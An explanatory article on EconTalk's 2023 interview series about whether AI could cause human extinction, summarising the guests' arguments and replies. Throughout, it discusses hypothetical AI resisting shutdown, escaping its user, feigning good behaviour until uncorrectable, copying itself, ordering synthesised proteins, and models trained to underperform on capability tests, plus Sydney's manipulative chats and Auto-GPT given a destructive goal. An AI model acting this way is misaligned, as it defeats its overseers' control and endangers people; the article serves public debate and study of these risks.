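# EconTalk's 2023 conversations on AI risk with Russ Roberts

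## EconTalk, its host and its AI episodes up to 2023

EconTalk is a weekly interview podcast about economics and, more loosely, how people live and think. The economist Russ Roberts has hosted it since it began in 2006. Between April and August 2023, he released five long interviews on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. His guests were the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Tyler Cowen, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Hoel, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz thought the danger was real and pressing, while Cowen and Andreessen thought the alarm was overdone.

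The Library of Economics and Liberty (Econlib), a website of free economics articles, books and reference works, publishes EconTalk. Liberty Fund, a private educational foundation, provides the website. The foundation's purpose, according to Econlib's *About Us* page, is to encourage study of "a society of free and responsible individuals". Episodes came out every two weeks from March 2006 and weekly from that summer. The first guest was Don Cox of Boston College, on parenting, according to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that joined the production in 2026. Milton Friedman appeared twice. The thousandth episode came out in June 2025. The show has continued to cover AI. Econlib's 2025 listing includes conversations with the technology investor Reid Hoffman and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and in a later episode the biographer Walter Isaacson discussed why people who fear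 AI go on building it.

The format has changed little. Roberts talks to one guest for about an hour, sometimes longer, and the episode appears on a Monday morning. Econlib keeps every episode in a free archive with a transcript, further reading and listeners' comments. Some episodes later get an "Extra", a short follow-up for discussion or teaching. Hoel's interview got one in February 2025, nearly two years after its release. Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025), by the Extra's author, summarizes Hoel's case with a comparison to wild deer: people bear the deer no malice but will still build a parking lot over their habitat.

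EconTalk had one guest at a time, so the guests in the 2023 AI debate never met on air. When a guest's argument needed a reply, Roberts had to give it himself or wait for a later guest. The debate therefore took place only across episodes, and Roberts shaped it by choosing which points to carry from one conversation to the next.

### Russ Roberts

Roberts is president of Shalem College in Jerusalem and a fellow of the Hoover Institution. He has written three novels that teach economics, a book on Adam Smith's moral philosophy and a study of how the expectation of bailouts contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. He is a free-market economist in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born critic of central planning. With the filmmaker John Papola he made two rap videos that set Hayek against John Maynard Keynes. The videos have had more than 12 million views, by Econlib's count.

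Hayek's knowledge problem is the part of his work that bears most on AI. Much of the knowledge a society depends on is local and unspoken, such as what a shopkeeper knows about the customers on one street or what a mechanic can tell from the sound of an engine. No planner, however able, can gather it all. Roberts discussed the problem at some length in an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason. A person who takes it seriously has reason to doubt that intelligence alone would let a machine run the world, and equally good reason to doubt that a regulator would know how to stop one. Roberts therefore came to the subject inclined to doubt both the prediction of catastrophe and the usual remedy, regulation.

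Roberts also knew some of his guests well, so he heard the case against alarm partly from within his own intellectual circle. Cowen had interviewed him for his podcast in May 2019, and Conversations with Tyler's *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator* (2019) covers Hayek, prayer and where classical liberalism has gone wrong.

### Language models and the spring of 2023

In these episodes, Roberts and his guests mostly use "existential risk" to mean a risk that something will wipe out humanity, and they use "extinction risk" to mean the same thing. Philosophers often use "existential risk" more broadly, to include disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin their prospects.

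Large language models prompted the interviews. These are neural networks, very large webs of adjustable numerical connections, that learn to predict text. Roberts tried to explain this to listeners who had never thought about it in his interview with Hoel, recorded on 6 March (EconTalk, 2023). He said that a program asked for a poem about love in the style of Dr. Seuss starts with "love", finds that "is" often comes next, then "a", and then has to choose between "game" and "form of war". It does not always choose the most common word, because the result would soon become dull.

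Hoel accepted this as a metaphor but corrected the mechanism. The model has only the network, with no table of phrases to consult, and training changes the network's connections until its guesses improve. He asked listeners to imagine alien neuroscientists who want a child to do well at mathematics. The child takes a test and gets half the answers right while the aliens record its brain. Without explaining anything to the child, they work backwards from each wrong answer, find which connections would have produced the right one, and rewire them. The child then does far better on the same test. Oddly, it also scores 80% on a new test of questions it has never seen.

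The analogy describes the real procedure fairly well. For each word in the training text, the network gives every possible next word a probability. If the word that actually came next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. The penalty is zero if the network was certain of the right word, about 0.7 if it gave that word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The computer then uses calculus to find which small change to each connection would lower the penalty, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to more text. Chatbot developers add a further stage, in which they reward answers that human raters prefer.

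Hoel drew two conclusions from this. The first was that "autocomplete" describes the task without specifying what the network must learn to do it well. Some grasp of human motives, for instance, helps in continuing a story. The second was that the engineers know how well the network scores but not how it achieves that score. Hoel called such networks black boxes about which we have no fundamental insight. That is a little too strong, since researchers had by then traced a few small mechanisms inside language models, but nobody could inspect a model of that size and work out how it would behave.

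Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers or users want. Engineers cannot program this behaviour into a language model line by line. They can only choose what to reward, and the network may pick up habits nobody asked for, either because they earn the reward or because they come from the training text.

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for the first time millions of people could ask a language model any question they liked. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its Bing search engine. Within days users were publishing conversations in which it was erratic and sometimes menacing. The best known was published by a *New York Times* reporter. Hoel wrote an essay about these events, "I Am Bing, and I Am Evil". Roberts had thought the title was a joke, but Hoel told him that the chatbot had produced the words itself.

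The Sydney transcripts require some care as evidence of misalignment, because a language model continues whatever text it receives, and Hoel himself said that some users had coaxed the model into playing a part. The transcripts show that one of the world's largest software companies had released a product to the public that it could not keep in character, but they do not establish that the system wanted anything.

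Roberts told listeners on 6 March that the Bing chatbot ran on the next generation of the model most people had tried. Eight days later OpenAI released that model, GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it. By the time the Hoel interview came out on 3 April, anyone willing to pay for a subscription could try GPT-4.

### The five interviews

EconTalk first aired the two guests most worried about extinction, then the two sceptics, then a third worried guest. In the show's summary of *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), Yudkowsky insists that everyone on earth will die once AI becomes smarter than people. A week later, Cowen replied to "the worriers", the show's name for people who think AI may cause human extinction. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) reposted the summary of his episode, in which he asks the worriers for a more convincing case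 and criticises them for being too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain.

| Guest | Released in 2023 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Hoel | 3 April (recorded 6 March) | Building things more intelligent than ourselves is dangerous in itself, and the public should have a say in it. |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 8 May | AI that is smarter than people will kill everyone, and nobody is ready to prevent it. |
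| Tyler Cowen | 15 May | The worriers have not made their case, and their remedies threaten freedom. |
| Marc Andreessen | 10 July | AI will make life better in almost every respect, and the fear that it will kill us is a mistake. |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 7 August (recorded 27 June) | Without serious action AI is likely to end badly, and public debate is too shallow to see it. |

Mowshowitz blamed that shallowness on people's assumption that one has to be either for technological progress or against it, as EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023) summarises his theory. This assumption leaves no room for someone who favours most technology but fears AI.

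The release dates can mislead. Mowshowitz's episode came out last in the series, but he and Roberts recorded it on 27 June, thirteen days before the Andreessen interview was released. Anything he said about Andreessen could draw only on what Andreessen had already written or said elsewhere. Hoel's interview predates GPT-4, so his remarks about what language models could not yet do describe older models than the ones his listeners knew.

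### Earlier conversations about AI

Roberts had been arguing about intelligent machines for years by 2023. Well before the first modern chatbots, he spent more than 90 minutes talking with the economist Robin Hanson about the possibility of a "singularity", a sudden social change driven by robots that would include much faster economic growth. Hanson later described their two-part disagreement in *Roberts On Robots*, on Overcoming Bias.

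Hanson argued that a brain is a large collection of cells that signal one another. Scientists know what the cells are made of and how neighbouring cells interact, he said, so a good enough model of the parts and their connections must turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the original. Roberts doubted that a brain is only its physical parts: "Being a religious person I'm capable of imagining something that is not observable." On wages, Hanson said that if trillions of immigrants stood offshore ready to work for a dollar an hour, admitting them all would push wages down to a dollar, and cheap robots would do the same for the tasks they took on. Roberts answered that cheap labour of one kind raises the pay of people whose work complements it, so nobody can work out the overall effect that simply.

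Economists still debate the wage question. Whatever its philosophical merits, the objection about the mind is now a weaker reason for calm. It counts against copying a brain, but the programs that unsettled people in 2023 learned from text rather than copying brains. They wrote essays and passed exams even though no one had settled what a mind is.

Extinction became the main subject on 1 December 2014, when Roberts interviewed Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, about his new book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in practically every field. According to the summary of EconTalk's *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that such machines will threaten human existence unless people act now to reduce the risk. The two men also discussed how likely the worst outcomes were and how such machines would affect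 jobs and human flourishing.

The urgency of that "now" depends on a chain of reasoning in the book. A system's intelligence is separate from its aims, so a brilliant machine could still pursue something pointless. Bostrom's well-known illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make more paper clips. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) explains that Bostrom devised it to counter the common picture of such a machine as an especially clever maths nerd, a human type with human limits. Almost any aim also gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and resist new orders, because these help with making paper clips as much as with anything else. And a system that understood its makers well enough could behave impeccably until they no longer had the power to correct it. If all of this holds, the work on control has to be done before such a machine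 is built.

Roberts was not persuaded. He wrote a lengthy follow-up to the episode, and when he looked back on it in EconTalk's interview with Hoel, he called himself a sceptic. He remembered Bostrom's case as the claim that an AI could come to understand people so well that it would trick them into doing its bidding. He recalled that his own stock answer in those years had been that one could just unplug it. But a machine with the talents Bostrom described would first manipulate whoever could unplug it. The answer does have force against the earlier steps in Bostrom's argument, since he would have to show that anyone would build such a capable machine before noticing that something was wrong with it. In 2014 he could not point to such a machine, or even to one that could write a passable essay.

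Two weeks after speaking to Bostrom, Roberts interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom he later listed among the sceptics. Marcus nevertheless suggested ways to raise programming standards so that advanced systems would be less likely to make mistakes with catastrophic effects (EconTalk, 2014). Roberts also interviewed Sam Altman, who was then running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. Altman went on to lead OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT and GPT-4.

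Early in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Roberts interviewed the technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom he described as "not scared at all". In that episode Roberts recommended an essay by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram on how ChatGPT might work. Roberts was still curious about the technology then and not much troubled by it. But on 6 March he said that Hoel's essay on Bing had given him a bad feeling in the pit of his stomach.

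## The arguments for danger: Hoel, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz

Erik Hoel thought Bostrom and others had made the case for danger too specific. When people hear about a machine that turns everyone into paper clips, he said, they quibble over whether that could happen and lose sight of the general worry. His own, more general argument is that people dominate the planet because of their intelligence, companies are building things that may become more intelligent than people, and nobody understands those things well enough to control them. The summary of EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023) adds that the technology is exclusively in the hands of profit-seeking companies.

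Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz were just as worried, for different reasons. Yudkowsky argued that training will give a superhuman AI goals that nobody chose, and that the AI will kill everyone while pursuing them. Mowshowitz thought that people could lose control without any attack, by handing AI one decision after another to keep up with their competitors.

### Hoel's case from intelligence

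Hoel told EconTalk that about 300,000 years ago there were something like nine human species, most of them probably close to ours in intelligence. Only ours is left, and he thinks it probably exterminated the rest. In one of his essays, he imagined the others around a campfire, inviting *Homo sapiens* to join them because it had better tools and might make them all more productive.

Other human species did go extinct, but the cause is less settled than Hoel made it sound. Changes in climate may have finished off some of them. People outside Africa also carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so our ancestors absorbed some Neanderthals as well as displacing them. If the other species were nearly as intelligent as ours, either a small advantage in intelligence was enough to doom them, which makes Hoel's warning more alarming, or something other than intelligence decided the outcome, which weakens his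 example.

The way companies make these systems also worried him. In his example, aliens who rewired a pupil's brain until the maths answers came out right could do so without learning how the pupil reached the answers or what else they had changed. He said evolution did something similar to people. It selected them only for spreading their genes, but they gained dangerous abilities as a side effect, and nobody would call them harmless on the ground that they are mere gene-spreaders. Roberts pointed out that schools also teach mathematics without knowing how a brain learns it. That is true, but teachers belong to the same species as their pupils, so they start with a fair idea of what a child might want.

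Hoel cited Sydney, the Bing chatbot, as evidence that control was already poor. In a long exchange with a *New York Times* reporter, it said it loved him, that he did not really love his wife, and that he should leave her. Hoel compared the model to an actor who can put on any mask, kind or evil, and does not know when to drop the act. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so a longer chat gives the model more text to build a character from. He noticed that many of the strangest exchanges began when users asked Sydney about itself. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations and what the chatbot could say about itself. Hoel thought these limits had only put a "butler mask" back on the model, and that much the same disorder lay beneath every such chatbot.

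Roberts asked whether Sydney could take the mask off again after Microsoft had put it back. Hoel said no, because the models of the time were too easily distracted to carry out a plan and Sydney had no goals beyond those its prompts set up. Sydney therefore supports only part of his case. Microsoft failed to foresee how its product would behave, but it changed that behaviour within days. Hoel feared a system that could pursue a goal competently.

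### The AI that has to move a box

Hoel's example of such a system was "Sydney 12.0", an imaginary successor more intelligent than a person. Its user asks it to move a box across a room. A good enough planner would look for anything that might stop the box from arriving. Somebody could switch the computer off, so the system has a reason to stay on. The user could give it a different job, so it also has a reason to get out of the user's reach. Both reasons follow from the instruction about the box, even though nobody programmed in a survival instinct or a dislike of orders.

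Almost any other goal would do the same, as in Bostrom's argument. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals converge on the same means, or instruments. Hoel believed that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was the first to make the point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system succeeds 99% of the time when nobody interferes, and that there is a 5% chance somebody switches it off before it finishes. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. If it can disable the switch, and doing so lowers the 99% to 98%, its overall chance rises to 98%. A system that gives weight only to the box will therefore disable the switch.

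But moving a box takes about a minute. Escaping from the user would take longer and might well attract attention, so the best plan is probably just to move the box. The argument is stronger for long, open-ended tasks, such as making as much money as possible, where somebody may interrupt at any time and extra resources always help. It also assumes that the system has only one goal. Developers can try to train a system to accept being switched off, but they then face the usual difficulty with alignment, which is that they can reward the behaviour they see without knowing whether it will last when the stakes are higher.

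The arguments for danger do not depend on machines feeling anything. Hoel, who did his doctorate on the neuroscience of consciousness, doubted that language models are conscious but stressed that science has no agreed way to tell. He argued that intelligence, unlike consciousness, is a matter of what a system can do. A Western town on a film set is fake because nobody can spend the night in its hotel, but he held that a system that acts intelligently across many tasks is intelligent, whatever is happening inside it. He thought unconscious machines would be worse successors to humanity than conscious ones, because a planet left to them might have no conscious experience.

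### Public pressure and a cap on test scores

Hoel wanted people to treat AI like climate change, as a problem that will last for decades and that the public should have a say in. He had no complete plan and thought it too early for one. He said that someone worried about the climate in 1970 would have done better to protest than to choose a carbon-capture technology. He openly wanted people to be frightened because he believed they rarely act on a threat until they are worked up about it.

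He suggested one specific measure, under which companies would give each new model a large battery of cognitive tests and agree, perhaps voluntarily but under public pressure, not to build anything that beat every human on all of it. They could still make a great deal of money, since a search engine can answer many questions well without outthinking everyone alive. Roberts teased him for being naive and asked whether the companies couldn't just train the model to do badly on the test.

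The objection is serious because training can change the behaviour that a test measures, so a company with a reason to hide a model's ability would also have the means. Inspectors would need to see how the company had trained the model as well as the model's final score. Hoel accepted that a test would not be enough by itself and saw it as part of a larger effort. He thought even a "middling job" might do. The world has done no better than that with nuclear weapons, which about nine countries have, though the number could easily have been far higher.

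The comparison with nuclear weapons came from George Orwell's 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". Orwell reasoned that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world back into barbarism or ended national sovereignty, but that one as costly as a battleship would probably end large wars while prolonging "a peace that is no peace". Hoel believed that advanced AI resembled the costly bomb. It took billions of dollars, enormous amounts of data and researchers who, according to an industry saying, cost as much as a star quarterback. Because so few companies could afford all this, he argued, governments and the public could monitor them.

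Hoel did not expect the companies to stop on their own. Roberts asked him to argue the other side as Sam Altman might, and Hoel said Altman might think that someone was bound to build the technology, so it had better be someone careful. Hoel called that an honourable motive but feared that it came with a bad way of weighing risks. He compared it with the reasoning of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a few months earlier. Someone who looks only at averages will take a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500, because its expected value is +40, but someone who cannot survive the loss should refuse it. Roberts agreed, and cited the writer Nassim Taleb's rule that you have to stay in the game.

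### Did only a few giant firms stay in the race?

Hoel's remedy depended on his forecast that at most ten companies, and perhaps only three, would be able to build leading models. He named Microsoft, Google and Facebook, doubted that start-ups would be among them, and expected it to get harder for anyone else to reach that level. Facebook had just lent a model to researchers, and somebody had posted all of it on the message board 4chan. Hoel predicted that the company would not lend out another, but in July 2023 its parent company, Meta, let almost anyone download the next one.

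He was largely right about the most capable models. In late 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the three, only Google was on his list, though Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI.

He was wrong about everyone else. Several companies now publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that others can run and alter them. The French start-up Mistral released its first open-weight model in September 2023, within six months of the interview coming out, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

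This weakens Hoel's remedy but not his warning. A regulator can watch three companies but cannot recall weights that people all over the world have downloaded. If open models are only months behind closed ones, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open one.

### Yudkowsky's chain of argument

Hoel said AI would become a problem at some point and that a middling effort might contain it, but Yudkowsky told EconTalk that people are neither prepared nor able to manage the risk. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and had been making this case for years. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018) is a transcript of an earlier conversation in which he made it, starting with what intelligence is and what makes it general. In 2025 he and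 his colleague Nate Soares published the argument as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they discussed in Sam Harris' *Can We Survive AI?* (2025).

The argument is hard to present in a fixed order because listeners object to different steps. One may doubt that a machine could want anything, while another readily accepts that but would simply switch the machine off. Yudkowsky addressed these doubts in a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine and in a series of other podcast interviews that spring.

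His argument applies even to machines without feelings. A chess program has no desire to win in the human sense, but it will defend its king against every attack, and its opponent does well to treat it as though it wanted to win. Similarly, he argued, a system that is very good at solving hard problems in the real world will steer events towards some outcomes and away from others. Companies will build such systems because customers pay for solutions to hard problems.

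Training determines which outcomes those are, and Yudkowsky did not expect them to be the ones the developers had in mind. Soares explained why on the podcast Clearer Thinking, using food as an example. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily when both were scarce. Once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to junk food, and a small gap between what they liked and what was good for them became a large one. An AI might likewise be helpful today because helpfulness earns rewards, but pursue something quite different once it has more options.

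Natural selection is an imperfect guide to AI training. It involved no foresight and no check on whether people had picked up the right goal, whereas developers can test a model, find bad behaviour and train it again. But Yudkowsky shared Bostrom's worry that a system could behave well only for as long as its makers could correct it, in which case good test results would not show that it was safe.

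Yudkowsky argued that an AI with strange goals would drive humans to extinction, though not out of hatred. People would be in its way, because it could use their atoms for something else and because they might build a rival. As an illustration, he described in the *Time* essay one way an AI could act from inside a computer. Some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, so an AI with an internet connection could have them produce the parts for artificial life forms of its own design. He thought people could be sure of losing to such an AI without knowing how it would win, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it.

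He thought an off switch would fail because an intelligent enough system would know about it and give nobody a reason to use it until the system had copied itself elsewhere or no longer needed its makers. For the same reason, he thought ordinary trial and error would not save us. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but the first failure with such a system could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

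Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of computer chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought a six-month pause would achieve little, and he did not expect researchers to solve alignment within a few years. In another interview that spring, he said he hoped the time gained by a halt would be used to make people more intelligent, so that they could do the alignment work.

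One objection to a long argument is that its conclusion can be much less likely than any single step. If there are five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 33% likely (0.8⁵). A one-in-three chance of extinction would still justify a great deal of alarm, but it is far from certainty. Yudkowsky would count the steps differently. He thinks survival requires a long run of things to go right, while there are many ways to die, and blocking one leaves the others open. Much therefore depends on whether developers can check a system's goals before it becomes too capable to correct. If they can, the argument for doom fails at an early step. Yudkowsky did not prove that they cannot, though in 2023 nobody could show him a method that worked.

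### Mowshowitz's argument from competition

Mowshowitz expected society to cope fairly well with what he called "mundane risk", meaning harms short of extinction, such as lost jobs, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) and a loss of meaning in people's lives. According to the summary of his EconTalk episode, the longer-term future of AI kept him up at night. He took the risk of a sudden AI takeover seriously, but argued that avoiding one would not be enough.

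A company might let an AI answer letters from customers. This saves money, so its competitors do the same. The company then lets the AI set prices, and later choose suppliers and hire staff. At first a manager checks each decision. But the checks are slow, and once the AI's judgement is usually better than the manager's, they also make the results worse. A rival that drops them will gain customers. The same pressure applies to an army that has to react quickly, or to an investor whose opponents trade by machine. Each can see that something is lost when people stop deciding, but any one that held back alone would be at a disadvantage.

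After enough of these steps, AIs control most of the money and make most of the decisions. People more often copy the systems that are best at gaining resources. By then nobody can easily switch the AIs off, because the economy runs on them. People depend on a process that they no longer direct and that doesn't particularly need them.

This route to disaster requires less than Yudkowsky's. No AI has to deceive its makers or escape from a laboratory, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks, so solving alignment in that narrow sense would not prevent the disaster. The argument does require AI that is better than people at nearly everything, including management, and a failure to agree on limits. Societies sometimes agree on such limits. Courts still use juries, for instance, though faster ways of reaching a verdict are easy to imagine. But courts, unlike companies, do not lose business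 to faster rivals, and a country that restrains its own companies may find that other countries do not follow.

The speed of AI progress matters because laws and habits take years to change. Mowshowitz was fairly reassuring about this when he and Roberts recorded the episode in June 2023, because he expected the big jumps in capability to slow down.

That was a reasonable expectation. Developers judge a language model partly by its pretraining loss, the average penalty for its wrong guesses about text it has not seen. The usual scaling laws relate this loss to a model's size, data and computing power, and they would suggest a slowdown. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, the first increase cuts that loss from 1.00 to 0.90 and the second only to 0.81.

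But developers found another way to improve models, by training them to reason at length before answering. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest far beyond GPT-4's abilities. That counts against Mowshowitz's forecast, though success in mathematics, where examiners can mark work right or wrong, is a poor guide to the management decisions his argument depends on.

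## The arguments against alarm: Cowen, Andreessen and the replies to them

Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen objected to different parts of the case for danger. Cowen expected AI to change a great deal but complained that those who feared extinction had not shown how AI would cause it. Andreessen thought anyone who imagines a machine deciding to kill people has misunderstood what a machine is. Mowshowitz replied to both on EconTalk and in his newsletter. He also tried to explain why two people he admired were making arguments he considered so poor.

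### Cowen's request for a model

In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen objected that people worried about AI risk had no model anyone could test, and said they should submit their case to peer review. A model in this sense is a set of stated assumptions from which a conclusion follows, preferably with numbers that later events could contradict. Climate scientists, for example, can use a model to calculate how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will raise temperatures, then compare the result with thermometer readings.

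The worriers had done a little more of this than Cowen's complaint suggests. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a peer-reviewed proof that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most goals favour actions that keep an agent's options open. That year the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. His figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Critics can dispute a particular figure, but they are all his own judgements, and no measurement available in 2023 could have shown them to be wrong.

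Mowshowitz called Cowen's request a selective demand for rigour. People rarely ask for a peer-reviewed model before they worry about a war or a new competitor, and nobody had produced one showing that advanced AI would be safe. He also doubted that any single model would satisfy the sceptics, because they reject different steps in the argument and a model that addressed one objection would leave out others. Some doubt that machines will ever outthink people, others that such machines would pursue goals, and others that they could do much harm from inside a computer.

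Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. Cowen put it on the people who wanted new restrictions, as a liberal economist usually would, while Mowshowitz put it on the companies that were building something they could not explain. The lack of a model is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near-certainty that everyone will die, but a much weaker reason to think the risk is small.

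Cowen had come close to that second inference in a March 2023 blog post. He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a transformative technology, just as nobody could in the early days of the printing press, and that societies should go ahead anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that total uncertainty about an outcome doesn't make it likely to be fine. Cowen could answer that distant predictions have a terrible record, so one frightening story among thousands deserves little weight. But the worriers' case rests on the possibility that AI will become more intelligent than people, which was never possible for the printing press.

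Cowen also gave political advice to people worried about AI. In May 2023, dozens of leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter recalled Cowen asking why the organisers had not recruited car dealers from Republican states, since they have a lot of political influence. Mowshowitz found such suggestions baffling. The advice may be shrewd as lobbying, but car dealers' signatures would not be evidence that the statement is true.

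### Freedom, the state and an uncertain gain

Cowen's other main objection was that the worriers would take away freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that was far from certain. This objection applies most directly to Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide halt. A state that could enforce the halt would know a good deal about what its citizens do with computers, and it might keep its new powers after the danger had passed.

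Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 10% and that a strict treaty has a one-in-five chance of preventing it. The treaty then removes two percentage points of risk, which, with about 8 billion people alive, would save 160 million lives on average. A worrier would say that hardly any loss of freedom could outweigh that. Cowen would question both the 10% and the one-in-five. He would also point out that the loss of freedom is certain, and that the calculation leaves out the benefits of the halted technology, such as new medicines.

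The objection is weaker against milder proposals. Hoel's cap on test scores could have been voluntary, and Mowshowitz wanted fewer restrictions on almost everything except the most advanced AI. A government that waits for an obvious emergency may also take far harsher powers than it would have needed earlier, so someone who cares about freedom has a reason to want modest rules beforehand.

### Dogs, jobs and growth

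In a 2023 Hayek lecture, Tyler Cowen offered a friendlier picture of life with machines more capable than people. He discussed AIs that would have their own economy, and compared people living with such machines to dogs living with humans. Dogs do not run the world or understand much of it, but plenty of them live very comfortably.

Mowshowitz asked why such a balance would hold. Dogs have done well because people like their company and can easily afford to feed them. People also bred them from wolves to suit human purposes, and they still decide which dogs may have puppies and put down the ones that bite. The wolves that stayed wild have lost about a third of their worldwide range. Anyone who expects AIs to keep people as people keep dogs has to explain why AIs would want to, and why they would still want to if the land and energy that people use became valuable for something else. This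 is harder to explain if AIs run an economy among themselves, because that removes one reason they might need people.

Cowen and Roberts also discussed on air how AI might change the job market and various parts of the economy. Cowen has since argued, in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, that the main bottleneck may be adoption rather than intelligence, so productivity gains could arrive more slowly than many people expect. He thinks initiative, charisma, taste and judgement may be worth more when intelligence is abundant. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, he said he did not expect AI to cause explosive economic growth. He estimated that it would raise annual growth by roughly half a percentage point, which would make a country about a fifth richer after 40 years than it would otherwise have been.

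Drug development illustrates his reasoning. If a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval, an AI that finished the laboratory work instantly would shorten the process by only a fifth. More intelligence in the laboratory would save no further time, because the remaining eight years would depend on how fast patients, hospitals and regulators could move.

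Mowshowitz suggested calling this the "lump of intelligence" fallacy, after the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. A sufficiently capable AI would also be used outside the laboratory, where it might design smaller trials or predict side effects well enough that fewer drugs failed. Cowen's bottlenecks are real and have slowed many earlier technologies, including electricity. But they are a better argument against sudden riches than against sudden danger, because the AI Yudkowsky imagines works in secret and would not wait for hospitals to adopt it.

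### Andreessen's case for more intelligence

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He published a long essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", on 6 June 2023. The firm's summary, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), adds that the free market should decide the future of AI. In *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an 80-minute EconTalk interview released a month after the essay, he argued that being better able to understand and generate knowledge improves results in every human activity.

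His evidence was decades of research on people, in which those who scored higher on intelligence tests tended to do better at school and at work, and to live longer. In the essay he imagined giving everyone some of that advantage. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist, doctor and business owner would have a tireless assistant.

Mowshowitz didn't dispute most of the benefits, and he used the tools himself. Andreessen's evidence, however, doesn't establish that AI is safe. The research shows that intelligence is good for the person who has it, but not that people benefit when somebody else has much more of it, which is the situation Hoel described with his extinct human species. An assistant that does what its user wants adds to the user's intelligence, but an AI with aims of its own would not. So Andreessen needed a separate reason to think that AI would remain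 an assistant.

### Can mathematics have goals?

In his essay, Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that animals fight to survive because they evolved to over billions of years, whereas AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. In his view, it has no more reason than a toaster to come alive and want something.

This is a fair warning against assuming that a machine must share humans' wish to dominate or their fear of death. But "code" is a misleading word for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Calling the model mathematics doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour either, since mathematics can also describe a guided missile, which still heads for its target.

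Mowshowitz replied that training selects for behaviour much as evolution does, a comparison Hoel had also made. If planning ahead or overcoming obstacles improves a network's score, the network will come to do more of it. The comparison has limits, because a network doesn't have to stay alive or reproduce during training. Training therefore doesn't directly select for a survival instinct, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require one.

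His second reply was that people would give AI systems goals anyway, and that some already had. Auto-GPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023, turned GPT-4 into an agent, an AI system that takes its own steps towards a goal. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model to break it into smaller tasks. The program then carried out the first task, for example by searching the web or writing a file, and fed the result back to the model to get the next step. This repeated until the model marked the goal as reached or the user stopped it. Within weeks, someone had told a version of it to destroy humanity. It looked up powerful nuclear weapons and posted some threats on Twitter, but got no further.

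In 2023 one could dismiss this because Auto-GPT often went round in circles and seldom finished anything difficult. It showed that people would give AI dangerous goals, but not that the AI could achieve them. Three years later, companies sell agents that work for long periods on their own. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has invested in Cognition, which makes such agents for programmers. In the firm's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he counts coding agents among the breakthroughs of the period.

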